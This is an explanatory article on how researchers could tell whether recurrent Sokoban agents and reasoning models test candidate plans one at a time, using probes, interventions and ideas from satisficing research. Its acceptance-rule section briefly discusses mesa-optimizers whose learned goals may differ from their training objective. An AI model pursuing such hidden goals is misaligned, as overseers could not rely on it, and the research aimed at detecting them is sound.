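# Detecting serial candidate testing in recurrent agents and reasoning models

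## What it means to test candidates one at a time

In serial candidate testing, a system reaches a decision by proposing one possible answer, checking it, and then either accepting it or moving on to another. A person with an unfamiliar bunch of keys does this when they try one key after another until the lock turns. Many ordinary computer programs work the same way because programmers wrote them to.

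Neural networks are harder to classify because nobody writes out their procedure. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs score well, and researchers then have to find out by experiment how it produces those outputs. Some networks that play puzzle games behave as if they try out options before acting, and some language models write text that looks like trying out options. Interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside, investigates whether either kind of network actually reaches its decision by proposing and rejecting candidates one after another.

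### Four ways to open a door

A candidate is any plan, part of a path or answer that a system could adopt. A check is an internal computation that accepts or rejects a candidate that has already been proposed. Serial candidate testing needs both, plus a mechanism that proposes a new candidate when one fails. When someone tries keys in a locked door, the keys are the candidates and the lock is the check.

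Refinement differs from testing candidates one at a time because it gradually improves one plan or answer and never rejects a candidate as a whole. A locksmith without the original key, for example, can open a lock by inserting a blank, twisting it, filing it a little where the pins have left marks, and inserting it again. Each of the many rounds involves a test of sorts, but the locksmith never throws the key away and starts on another.

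A person might instead look over the whole ring of keys before trying any in the lock. One key is too long, another is brass like the lock, and a third has the right sort of head. These impressions compete until one key stands out. In parallel competition like this, a system holds several candidates at once and the strongest suppresses the rest. Because the system never tests a candidate alone, there is no order of testing.

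The person who lives in the house reaches for the right key without trying the others. They may have learned which one it was by trial and error years ago, but they don't repeat that process now. Similarly, a fixed learned policy maps each situation to an action without forming or rejecting candidates.

An observer across the street sees all four people open the door and can't tell their methods apart by timing alone. A lucky guesser is quick, and a resident with forty locks to remember may be slow. The boundaries between the categories are also blurry. To solve 5x + 2 = 3x + 10, one can guess x = 1, substitute it, see that the sides differ, and keep guessing until x = 4 works. One can also subtract 3x from both sides, subtract 2, and divide by 2. With the second method, nothing is rejected because the rules for changing the equation already exclude invalid steps, so the test is built into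 how each step is proposed. A network could change in a similar way as it learns, producing fewer observable rejections as its proposals improve. A lack of visible rejections on easy problems is therefore weak evidence that a network has no check.

Whether a change counts as refining a candidate or rejecting it also depends on how large the candidates are. If a system drops its whole route for one box in a puzzle and keeps the rest of its plan, it has refined the plan and rejected the route. Any claim about serial testing therefore has to specify the size of the candidates.

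### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gave the classic account of choosing this way. Standard economic theory assumed a chooser who could put a value on every possible outcome and rank them all. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity, and proposed a much cruder pay-off function that is 1 if an outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. In his example, a homeowner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The owner sells at the first offer of at least that amount. In 1956 Simon gave the name satisficing to this strategy of accepting the first candidate that is good enough, without comparing it with others.

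A related term in artificial-intelligence research is generate-and-test, in which a generator produces possible solutions and a test identifies a real one. This doesn't have to involve satisficing, which adds the rule about when to stop. For example, a program can generate and test every option one at a time, keep track of the best so far and pick it at the end.

Because of that rule, a satisficer needs no stored ranking of alternatives. It only has to compare the current candidate with the standard. Once a candidate fails, the system can discard it, except perhaps for a note not to try it again. The alternatives don't have to be comparable either. Simon considers someone weighing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work. If each component Vᵢ of the pay-off has its own minimum kᵢ, a job is satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i, so the person doesn't have to decide how much salary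 a better climate is worth.

In an appendix, Simon calculates the best standard for the house seller, an acceptance price equal to what the seller could expect on average by refusing today and choosing well on later days. Suppose each day's best offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller has to sell by the third day. On day three the seller must accept whatever is offered, which averages $15,000, so on day two the seller should refuse anything lower. Waiting on day one is then worth $16,250, so the seller should refuse anything below that on the first day. The seller doesn't keep a ranking of offers, only this one number, which falls as the deadline nears. But calculating it requires full knowledge of the odds, which real sellers lack. Simon expected them to start high and adjust as offers came in. More generally, he expected standards to rise when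 good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

Stopping at the first acceptable candidate can save a great deal of effort. Simon describes a chess player who picks a move that seems to lead to a won position, goes through the opponent's replies, finds one that spoils the win, drops the move and tries another. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but when Simon followed this kind of programme in two middle-game positions, he had to look at fewer than 100 lines in each. Stopping early can also lead to a worse choice. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can do very well when they aren't.

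*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A satisficer falls outside this definition because it accepts the first plan that meets a pass mark, without looking for the highest value. If an experimenter looks for stored values of rival plans in a neural network and finds none, that is evidence against ranking, but the network could still be testing plans one at a time against a pass mark.

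### Sokoban and the agent that plays it

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. Looking ahead helps because one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the failure shows. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class of problems with no known method that stays fast as the puzzles grow.

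Researchers mostly use a set of computer-generated levels called Boxoban. Each level is a 10×10 grid whose outer ring is wall, which leaves an 8×8 playable area with four boxes and four targets. The levels come in three grades: unfiltered, medium and hard. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built the harder grades from levels that trained agents had failed to solve in ten attempts.

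In the set-up of Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent gets −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Finishing a four-box level in 30 steps, with no box moved off its target, scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. Four wasted steps lose 0.4 points directly, and more in practice, because training also discounts later rewards by 3% a step. Training should therefore remove wandering unless it brings a benefit.

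The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, an architecture that Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced. An LSTM is a network with a memory, in which learned gates control how much of the old memory survives each update. A ConvLSTM arranges the memory as a grid, so that every square of the board has its own small set of memory values and exchanges information with its neighbours. The main version, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times for each move. One pass through the stack is a tick. If i is the encoded picture of the board and s the memory, then the update for one move is

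s_new = f(f(f(s_old, i), i), i),

where f, the same function with the same weights each time, is one tick. The memory then carries over to the next move, so work done during one move is available during the next. A last block of ordinary layers turns the result into a probability for each of the four moves, together with an estimate of the total reward to come. That estimate is a single number for the whole situation and gives no separate verdict on any particular plan.

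The agent is trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. It gets no simulator of the game and no search code. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their copy on 900,000 unfiltered levels for about two billion steps. It has 1,285,125 weights, which is very small by current standards. Guez and colleagues printed a figure of about 2.04 million for the same design, but later confirmed to Taufeeque's team that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the printed figures were typographical errors. They also give the step penalty as −0.01, a tenth of the later value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of the network's weights, uses the copy that Taufeeque's team released. Bush and colleagues trained a separate network for 250 million steps on a symbolic version of the board, so findings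 about "the DRC agent" don't all concern the same network.

In one sense every such agent is a policy, a learned function from what it has observed to what it does next. Serial candidate testing is a claim about mechanism, about how the agent arrives at its actions. An agent that imitated the procedure perfectly but skipped the proposals and rejections would be a fixed learned policy, however well it played. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, and asked whether it would make sense to deny that a network plans if it imitates a planning procedure almost perfectly, which is a fair point for their purposes.

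### The acceptance rule

The mechanism matters partly because, if a network does test candidates, some computation inside it determines which ones pass, and that acceptance rule may not match what training rewarded. In a hypothetical Sokoban agent, the reward might favour short solutions while the learned check only registers whether every box has a clear path to some target. On the training levels, plans that passed the check would usually be short too. On larger levels, the agent might accept needlessly long plans, and someone who had found the check could have predicted this.

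Taufeeque and colleagues connect their work to a wider worry about mesa-optimizers (a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and co-authors), which are AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Such a system may have goals that differ from its training objective. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language account from their organisation FAR.AI, presents the Sokoban agent as an early step towards detecting such systems automatically, understanding their goals and changing them.

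An acceptance rule isn't necessarily a goal. It could simply check that a path doesn't run into a wall. A fixed learned policy can also go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, but it has no judgment of candidates that a researcher might be able to locate and read.

### Reasoning models and Countdown

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, whose traces contain self-correction. A trace may appear to show serial candidate testing, with the model stating an answer, testing it, rejecting it and trying again. This text may or may not describe the computation that determined the final answer.

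Countdown, an arithmetic game named after a British television show, suits the study of such traces. The player gets a few numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them, using each number at most once. (Some research versions require all of them.) With the numbers 25, 4, 8 and 6 and a target of 86, a first attempt might be 25 × 4 + 8 − 6 = 102, and the next 25 × 4 − 8 − 6 = 86. There are many wrong candidates, and each takes one line of arithmetic to check, so a reader can see where each attempt begins and whether it fails.

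### Reading and changing hidden states

A network's hidden state is the set of numbers inside it part-way through a computation. In the DRC agent, each of the three layers has 64 of these numbers for every square of the board, for a total of 192 per square. A language model has a long list of such numbers at every layer for each word or piece of a word in its text.

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a stated quantity from those numbers. For each possible label, it multiplies the numbers by learned weights and adds up the results, then picks the label with the largest total. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. With 32 input numbers and five labels (up, down, left, right, never), each probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. As a control, they trained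 the same kind of probe on the raw board. The labels come from what the agent went on to do, which is an important limitation for studying serial testing because an abandoned candidate never gets a label of its own. Researchers have to infer it from a reading that appears and later vanishes.

Even an accurate probe may pick up information that the network never uses. An intervention tests for use: researchers change the activations or the weights and see whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change to the hidden state h that lifts a probe's reading to a chosen level α. If p is the probe's list of weights, the new state is

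h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p).

If the reading is already high enough, h stays the same. Otherwise, h moves in the direction of p just far enough to bring the reading up to that level. If the agent then pushes the box the way the edited reading indicates, the plan in the hidden state is guiding its actions. This test doesn't show how the plan formed, because refinement, competition between rival paths, and a series of rejected attempts could all produce the same finished plan.

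## Signatures that would separate serial testing from a fixed policy

### The equivalence problem

Nobody can tell from a system's moves alone whether it tests candidates. Suppose a Sokoban program proposes and checks plans one at a time, always finishes within a million steps, and settles on one particular move for each board. Someone could run it on every board in a finite collection and record the moves in a table. A player that only looks up moves in the table would match the program on all of those boards without forming or rejecting any plans. The table could also list how long to wait before each move, so measuring the pauses wouldn't distinguish them either. In general, any search that ends in bounded time computes some function from inputs to actions, and a large enough fixed policy can reproduce that function on a finite set of inputs.

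A trained agent is unlikely to be a lookup table. The one that Bush and colleagues studied solves 97.3% of unfiltered Boxoban levels that were not in its training data. But a fixed learned policy can also generalise if training has compressed many situations into rules that work on new boards. A fixed number of layers doesn't rule out testing either. If a loop tests one candidate per pass and runs at most ten times, a programmer can replace it with ten copies of its steps, and the program will still test up to ten candidates.

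Economists had the same problem with satisficing, which lecture slides from Columbia University split into two cases. If a shopper always looks through the options in the same order, satisficing predicts the same choices as picking the favourite from a fixed ranking. For example, if the order is A, B, C and only B and C are good enough, the shopper takes B whenever it is on the shelf and C when the shelf holds only A and C, just like someone who ranks them B, C, A. If the order can change from one choice to the next, satisficing fits any choices, because the shopper could always have found every option good enough and taken the first one they saw.

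Response times that rise by a constant amount with each extra item don't prove that a system checks items one by one. The psychologist Saul Sternberg found this pattern in 1966 in people searching a memorised list, and many researchers came to treat it as proof of serial checking. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why a parallel system can produce the same pattern. Suppose one item takes 40 milliseconds of full effort. A serial system takes 200 milliseconds to check five items. A parallel system that splits its effort equally among the five also takes 200 milliseconds, and in both systems each extra item adds 40 milliseconds. The two systems differ in what they have completed partway through. After 100 milliseconds, the serial system has finished two items and half-finished a third, while the parallel system has half-finished all five. Psychologists had to infer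 these intermediate states from people's errors, but researchers can stop a neural network after any tick and examine its state directly.

In programs with explicit rules, the line between policy and search can be exact. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns sets of rules for solving planning problems. Most of the rules have to work whichever permitted option the program takes, so it never needs to go back over those decisions. A special "choose" rule picks an object and marks a point to return to, because only one of the candidates has to work. If at most d choices are nested and each has at most n candidates, trying every combination takes at most nᵈ runs, which stays manageable when d is small and fixed. With the learned rules, the procedure solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, more than any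 of three rival planners. The program follows a policy at some decisions and searches at others. A trained network could do the same, but its choice points aren't labelled.

Researchers therefore need to look at internal states, intervene on them, or test the system outside its training range. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent outside its training range, on boards larger than 10×10. The agent's final block accepts only one board size, so they replaced it with probes that read the next move from the hidden state. The altered agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. It can't have memorised those moves, but a rule that extends a path one square at a time also works on a larger board, so the result doesn't rule out refinement, competition or serial testing.

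### What existing definitions ask for

Published definitions of search and planning differ in what they include, which affects what researchers look for and what they conclude if they don't find it.

Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as picking the highest-valued plan and based their tests on that definition. They used a probe to look for a stored value for each plan and found none. They also found no correlation between the thinking time the agent needs on a level and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines there. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick the best. Neither result is much evidence against serial testing. A satisficer wouldn't store such values, and the number of candidates it tries depends on the order in which it proposes them, which may be nothing like A*'s. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge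 that the rest of their evidence fits either search or gradual refinement.

Bush and colleagues use a wider definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This includes satisficers and agents that rank their options. They accept signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. In one of their examples, the probes first show a blocked route for a box and later a longer route that works. A serial tester would produce this sequence by rejecting the blocked route. Refinement could produce it by changing the route square by square, and competition could produce it if the longer route was present from the start but too weak for the probes to detect. An agent can therefore meet this definition without our knowing which of these mechanisms it uses.

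*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* likens the strength of a path's activations to a value function, because stronger paths suppress conflicting ones. This is a third meaning of evaluation, in which paths compete in parallel and don't need a separate accept-or-reject step.

### Six signatures

These definitions weren't designed to identify serial testing, so it helps to work out from the procedure itself what traces it should leave. The table lists six traces and what would be expected for each under each rival mechanism.

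| Signature | Serial candidate testing | Fixed learned policy | Refinement | Parallel competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One candidate at a time is decodable | Yes, and another replaces it if it fails | At most the final choice | One plan that changes bit by bit | Several at once, fading to one |
| 2. A verdict follows the proposal and depends on both candidate and goal | Yes | No | Perhaps an error signal | Shifting strengths, no separate verdict |
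| 3. The verdict controls whether the system stops or proposes again | Yes | No verdict to act on | An error signal changes the next adjustment | Weakening the leader lets a rival through |
| 4. The system remembers rejected candidates and doesn't retry them | Yes, if it keeps a record | No rejected candidates | No whole candidate rejected | Losers stay suppressed but may recover |
| 5. Stopping time depends on where the first acceptable candidate falls in the proposal order | Yes | No | Depends on how far the first draft is from a good plan | Depends on the gap between the strongest candidates |
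| 6. The system doesn't hold values of several alternatives together for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it holds their relative strengths |

The first signature requires candidates that compete with each other. A Sokoban agent may hold routes for four different boxes at once because it needs all four, but two routes for the same box would be a sign of competition. Ordinary probes that pick one label per square can miss this, because they output a single direction even if the network represents two almost equally strongly. Researchers therefore have to look at the scores for all the labels before the probe picks the largest.

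Researchers also have to guess how the network encodes its candidates. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only a little better than probes given the raw board. Probes for what would happen at each square worked far better on the same agent. If the team had tried only the probes for future actions, they might have concluded that there was no plan to read. In an intermediate case, a system switches back and forth between half-checked candidates. Townsend warns that some tests based on partly finished work can't distinguish this from true parallel processing.

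A verdict has to depend on the candidate and the goal together. Suppose a level has two versions, one that only route A solves and one that only route B solves. A signal that means "this works" should be high for each route in the version it solves and low in the other. If it is high for A in both versions, it may only reflect that A is a familiar kind of route. If it is high for both routes in one version, that version may just be easier. If the network already encodes that B fails before B appears as a plan, that information may be shaping the proposals, in which case there is no later check to find.

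The third signature is how the system responds when an experimenter edits its verdict on a candidate. If the verdict on a good candidate is changed to "fail", a serial tester should drop that candidate and propose another. If the verdict on a bad candidate is changed to "pass", it should stop searching and act on that candidate. The edit must leave the candidate itself unchanged, because otherwise the experimenter has only changed the plan directly. A random edit of the same size serves as a control, since any large enough disturbance may make a network change its plan. Competition between candidates can also produce the first result, because a runner-up takes over when the leader weakens. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the replacement was already active before the edit. If it was, competition may explain the switch.

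Serial testing doesn't require a memory of rejected candidates. A system that keeps no record of them may test some again, which is inefficient but still serial testing. A system can also avoid repeats without such a record if it works down a fixed list and stores its position.

The absence of stored values is the weakest of the six signatures. It counts against ranking and competition, but a fixed learned policy and refinement also predict it, and a probe may fail to find values that are there. Some serial testers also store one value, for the best candidate so far. The strongest evidence would be a verdict that appears after a proposal and, when an experimenter flips it, changes whether the system tries again.

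### Counting the tries

Serial testing also makes numerical predictions. Four boxes can go to four targets in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so a hypothetical Sokoban agent that tests one pairing at a time has 24 candidates. Suppose it draws them at random and keeps no record of failures. Each try then passes with the same probability p. To stop at try k, the agent has to fail k − 1 times and then pass, so

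P(stop at try k) = (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p,

and the average number of tries is 1/p. If only one pairing is acceptable, p is 1/24 and the average is 24 tries. If two are acceptable, it is 12.

Now suppose the agent never repeats a rejected pairing. Picture all n candidates in a shuffled row, with m acceptable ones among them. The acceptable candidates divide the n − m others into m + 1 gaps, counting the stretches at both ends, and by symmetry each gap contains (n − m)/(m + 1) candidates on average. The agent works through the first gap and then makes one more try, so the average is

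(n − m)/(m + 1) + 1 = (n + 1)/(m + 1).

With 24 candidates, a search that remembers failures takes 12.5 tries on average if one candidate is acceptable and about 8.3 if two are. Remembering failures reduces the average number of tries by nearly half in the first case and about a third in the second.

Long runs distinguish the two kinds of agent better than averages do. If only one of the 24 pairings is acceptable, an agent that remembers its failures always finishes by the 24th try, but one that forgets them has a 36% chance of needing more than 24. The forgetful agent's chance of passing on the next try stays at 1/24, while the other agent's rises to 1/12 on the 13th try and to certainty on the 24th.

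Pooling easy and hard levels can make a constant chance of success look like a falling one. Suppose a forgetful agent has a constant 50% chance of passing on each try in half the levels and a constant 10% chance in the rest. Over all levels, 30% of first tries pass but only 24% of second tries do, because most of the unfinished levels are hard. If the agent has learned to propose good candidates first, the formula for a random order also no longer applies, and researchers have to read the order from the network.

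Serial and parallel testing both tend to finish sooner when more candidates are acceptable, so faster stopping alone doesn't show that testing is serial. Townsend notes that adding targets to a display of fixed size can show whether people stop at the first target, but generally not whether they look at items one by one. Displays made up entirely of targets are more informative. A serial searcher stops after one item however many there are, just as the formula gives (n + 1)/(n + 1) = 1 when every candidate is acceptable. In many parallel systems, search time falls as targets are added. For example, if four independent candidates each take a random, exponentially distributed time averaging 12 ticks, the first finishes after 3 ticks on average.

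An experimenter could adapt this to Sokoban with levels in which every route for a box works and only the number of routes varies. If the agent stopped sooner as routes were added, that would count against a standard serial tester. If it stopped later, the result would be ambiguous, because closely matched routes that suppress one another may take longer to settle. A more direct experiment would first read which routes the agent proposes, and in what order, and then move a wall so that the first workable route comes second in one version of the level and fifth in another. A serial tester should need three more tries when the workable route comes fifth. Because the DRC agent always runs three ticks per move, its stopping time would have to be defined as the tick at which its plan settles, or the move at which it stops pacing and pushes a box.

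### Why averages can hide a switch

Researchers often average a measurement over many episodes, which can make a sudden change of candidate look like gradual improvement. Suppose a plan starts 40% correct and jumps to 90% when the system replaces a bad candidate with a good one. In five episodes, the jump comes at ticks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, so the average at those ticks is 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. A system that improves every plan by ten points per tick produces the same averages. But at the third tick, the switching system's individual plans are at 90%, 90%, 90%, 40% and 40%, while the gradually improving system's plans are all at 70%.

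Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and measured how well the plan decoded at each tick predicted what the agent went on to do. On average, the predictions improved over the ticks. They describe this as iterative improvement of the agent's plans. The averaged curve fits refinement, but it fits serial testing equally well if the agent reached its final candidate at different ticks in different episodes. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how much of the improvement within a single episode arrives in one tick.

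Neuroscientists have long argued over the same issue. An averaged brain signal may climb smoothly even if it jumps once, abruptly, on each trial. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* fitted both steps and ramps to individual trials, and each fitted about half of the trials better. The paper favoured ramps based on other evidence.

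Single trials can also show that a process is gradual. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons at once while monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. Averaged over trials, the signal rose smoothly, but on individual trials it wandered up and down as it drifted towards a threshold. This fits a race between two running totals of evidence, one for each direction. Such a signal can fall without any candidate having failed a check, so a dip in a probe's reading is weak evidence of rejection unless a verdict comes before it. Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage here because they can record every activation exactly and rerun the same episode with one thing changed.

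### How economists test for satisficing

Economists can infer little from final choices, so they look at what people do before choosing. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) gives two predictions for when an experimenter can see which options someone examines and in what order. The chosen option should be the last one examined, unless the person has looked at everything, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether they keep looking.

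Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested people without tracking what they looked at. Students chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a chain of three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out a value took effort. They could change their selection at any time. The computer paid them whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, and they learned which moment only afterwards. This gave them a reason to keep the best option found so far selected, and the record of clicks showed how each student's provisional choice changed.

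If people evaluate one option at a time and switch only when they find a better one, the value of the selected option should never fall. For almost 70% of the 76 students, more than 90% of the recorded selections fitted this pattern. Caplin and colleagues compared each student with simulated students who clicked at random, and 68 of the 76 followed the pattern more closely than at least 95% of their simulations. They also considered whether students looked at every option but miscalculated the values. This explanation fitted the data only if the errors were very large, and even then it predicted better choices from the large, complicated sets than students made.

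To test the stopping rule separately, Caplin and colleagues assumed that everyone facing the same kind of set had the same pass mark v̄, with some random variation. The probability of stopping with an option worth v is then Φ(v − v̄), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone whose option is a dollar above the pass mark stops about 84% of the time, and someone whose option is a dollar below it stops about 16% of the time. For the simpler sums, the estimated pass marks were $9.54 with 10 options, $11.18 with 20 and $15.54 with 40. The rule correctly described between 78% and 90% of decisions to stop or continue, depending on the kind of set, compared with 50% for guessing. A fixed time limit explained the students' behavior much less well. Students who found a high value on their first selection stopped early, and those who switched most often took longest.

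The students' pass marks differed from those an ideal searcher would use. In Caplin and colleagues' model, the best pass mark is the value at which the expected gain from looking further equals the cost of looking. This value doesn't depend on the number of options, but the students set higher pass marks when there were more options. The best mark should also fall as the two minutes run out, because later clicks are less likely to count, but the team found no sign that the students' marks fell. They suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works tolerably in many settings, which was Simon's original idea.

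About half of the students (53%) tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom, and the lower the best option was, the less likely they were to find it. For the other students, the effect of position was smaller and not statistically significant. A Sokoban agent that proposes candidates in a fixed order might show a similar weakness on levels where its usual first candidates are passable but poor.

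The method needs changes before it can work on a network. The clicks record only options that became the best so far. If a student worked out a sum, found it too small and moved on, the clicks don't show it, and a study of serial testing needs to find those rejections. The rule that values never fall doesn't carry over either. A network that drops a failed plan before proposing another may well propose a worse one next, so a fall in plan quality is compatible with serial testing. The pass mark is easier to transfer. Researchers could estimate how good a plan has to be before the agent stops revising it, and test whether that threshold predicts when it stops on new levels.

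Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked the eye movements of people choosing under time pressure and found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search. The participants were also good at picking the best of the items they had looked at. A network could similarly check plans one at a time, keep the best so far, and settle for it when time runs short.

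## Behavioural experiments: added thinking steps and pacing in Sokoban agents

Guez and colleagues treated playing better with more time to think as one of three behavioural marks of planning, along with generalising to new levels and learning from little data. To test it, they replaced up to ten of a trained agent's actions at the start of each level with no-ops, which leave the board unchanged while the agent's memory keeps updating. With the extra steps, DRC agents solved about 5% more of a set of 5,000 medium levels. A simpler LSTM agent, whose memory isn't arranged as a grid, didn't improve, so having a memory isn't enough by itself to benefit from extra steps.

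Guez and colleagues concluded that DRC agents compute and refine a strategy through a series of identical steps. That description fits refinement, but it also fits a loop that proposes and checks one candidate per pass, or a fixed policy that takes more passes to compute than one move allows. Later experiments examined which levels benefit from extra thinking steps and what the agent does without them.

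### Which levels benefit

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps, or 18 ticks, raised their agent's solve rate on medium levels by a net 4.7 percentage points, from about 77% to 81%. The agent solved 6.87% of levels only with the extra time and 2.23% only without it. It solved another 19% in both conditions but scored higher with the extra time, and 5% in both conditions but scored lower with the extra time.

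In one of the rescued levels, the agent without extra time first pushes a box one square to the right. When it then tries to bring a second box to its target, it blocks the way for a third and loses the level. With six thinking steps, it moves the second box to its target first, which leaves room for the others. In a different level, the extra time makes the agent start with the wrong box and go back for the others, so it finishes later than it would have without it.

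Across the rescued levels, the agent without extra time puts its first box on a target about four steps too early. Taufeeque and colleagues selected these levels because the agent failed them without extra time, so hasty pushes are bound to be common among them. But the agent normally takes more than six moves to place its first box, which suggests that the thinking steps do more than delay it. Taufeeque and colleagues are moderately confident that the extra time lets the agent extend its plan to account for the later boxes.

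The levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions. DRC(1,1), a smaller agent with one layer and one tick per move, also solves more levels when given thinking steps, but their optimal solutions aren't longer than those of the levels it already solved.

### Extra time and extra tries

Suppose each thinking step gave the agent one more try, with the same chance of success on every level it hadn't yet solved. Six steps rescued 29% of the levels it otherwise failed (6.87 of 23.4 percentage points), which implies a 5.6% chance per step. At that rate, 32 steps would rescue 84% of its failures. The real agent's solve rate, however, falls slightly when it is given more than 16 steps.

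The drop is harder for serial testing to explain than a plateau would be. A plateau could occur because some levels may be too hard however many tries the agent gets, but a satisficer that has accepted a good plan should stop looking and keep it. Yet the agent solves one level from outside the Boxoban collection with up to 16 thinking steps and fails it with 32 or more. Either it replaced a good plan with a bad one, or the good plan deteriorated. Another possible explanation is unfamiliar input. The agent had no way to wait during training, so it would seldom have seen the same board dozens of times in a row, and its memory may drift into states it never learned to use.

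Extra thinking steps don't make every level with an obvious route solvable either. Taufeeque and colleagues built levels in which the agent has to push boxes through zig-zag lanes, and tested the version of the agent that they had adapted to larger boards. It solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it got. It pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete path. The agent seems to be limited by the length of path it can build. The number of tries can't be the limit, because such a level offers few alternatives. Extra steps do help elsewhere. The same agent solves one large level only when it gets 128 thinking steps.

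A* repeatedly expands the most promising board position it has reached, judged by the moves so far plus an estimate of the moves remaining. Taufeeque and colleagues calculate this estimate by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. The number of positions expanded is a rough measure of how many alternatives the program has to check to guarantee the shortest solution, but it doesn't track the thinking time that the agent needs.

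The time the agent needs does track solution length. Together, the two results suggest that this time depends more on how long the plan has to be than on how many alternatives the agent has to rule out. This is slight evidence that the agent extends a plan gradually rather than making repeated attempts. The evidence is weak because the agent's candidates may not match A*'s, and a serial tester that traced each candidate square by square would also need longer for long solutions.

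### How the benefit changes during training

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the effect over training by comparing the solve rate with eight thinking steps to the rate with none. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps, when the agent was still fairly weak. Even at 100 million steps, it solved only 48% of medium levels. On hard levels the benefit kept growing until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) reported the same decline, but only on the comparatively easy levels.

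Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent gets better at judging when to take time on medium levels, so forced thinking time helps less. The benefit would also decline if the agent tested candidates serially and its first proposals improved, or if it had turned more of its solutions into fixed responses.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, give a theoretical reason to expect fading. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning with thought actions, which change the agent's internal state but don't affect the world or earn any reward. An optimal policy never uses them. If an agent thinks k times and then acts, its expected reward is γᵏ times what it would get by acting the same way at once, where γ is the discount factor and is less than 1. An agent that is still learning may nevertheless choose a thought.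 It does so when

γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every action a,

where s is the state of the world, τ and τ′ are the internal states before and after the thought, v is the expected reward from a state, and q is the expected reward from taking action a first.

Their example is a corridor with a reward at one end and an agent with two internal states, one in which it walks away from the reward and one in which it walks towards it. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to switch to the good state and then walk. After four rounds it switches only when it is far from the reward, and after ten it never switches. A small network can't store the best move for every Sokoban board, so its thinking need not disappear altogether. But the agent in the corridor learns when thinking helps, and its thinking only selects a way of acting that it already has. It never proposes a candidate and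 rejects it, so an agent can learn to time its thinking well without testing anything.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their own agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies that solved more additional medium-difficulty levels when given five thinking steps also had plans that probes could read more accurately. The correlation is strong, but both quantities rise during training, so it doesn't show that one causes the other.

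### Pacing

The trained agent also takes extra time when it isn't given added thinking steps. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box and returns to exactly the same board state. The loop loses few points compared with the difference between winning and failing. Before discounting, the 30-move win described earlier is worth 11 points, while placing three boxes and then running out of time after 120 moves is worth 3 − 12 = −9. A four-move loop loses 0.4 points, so it breaks even if it raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points. With discounting, the required increase is larger.

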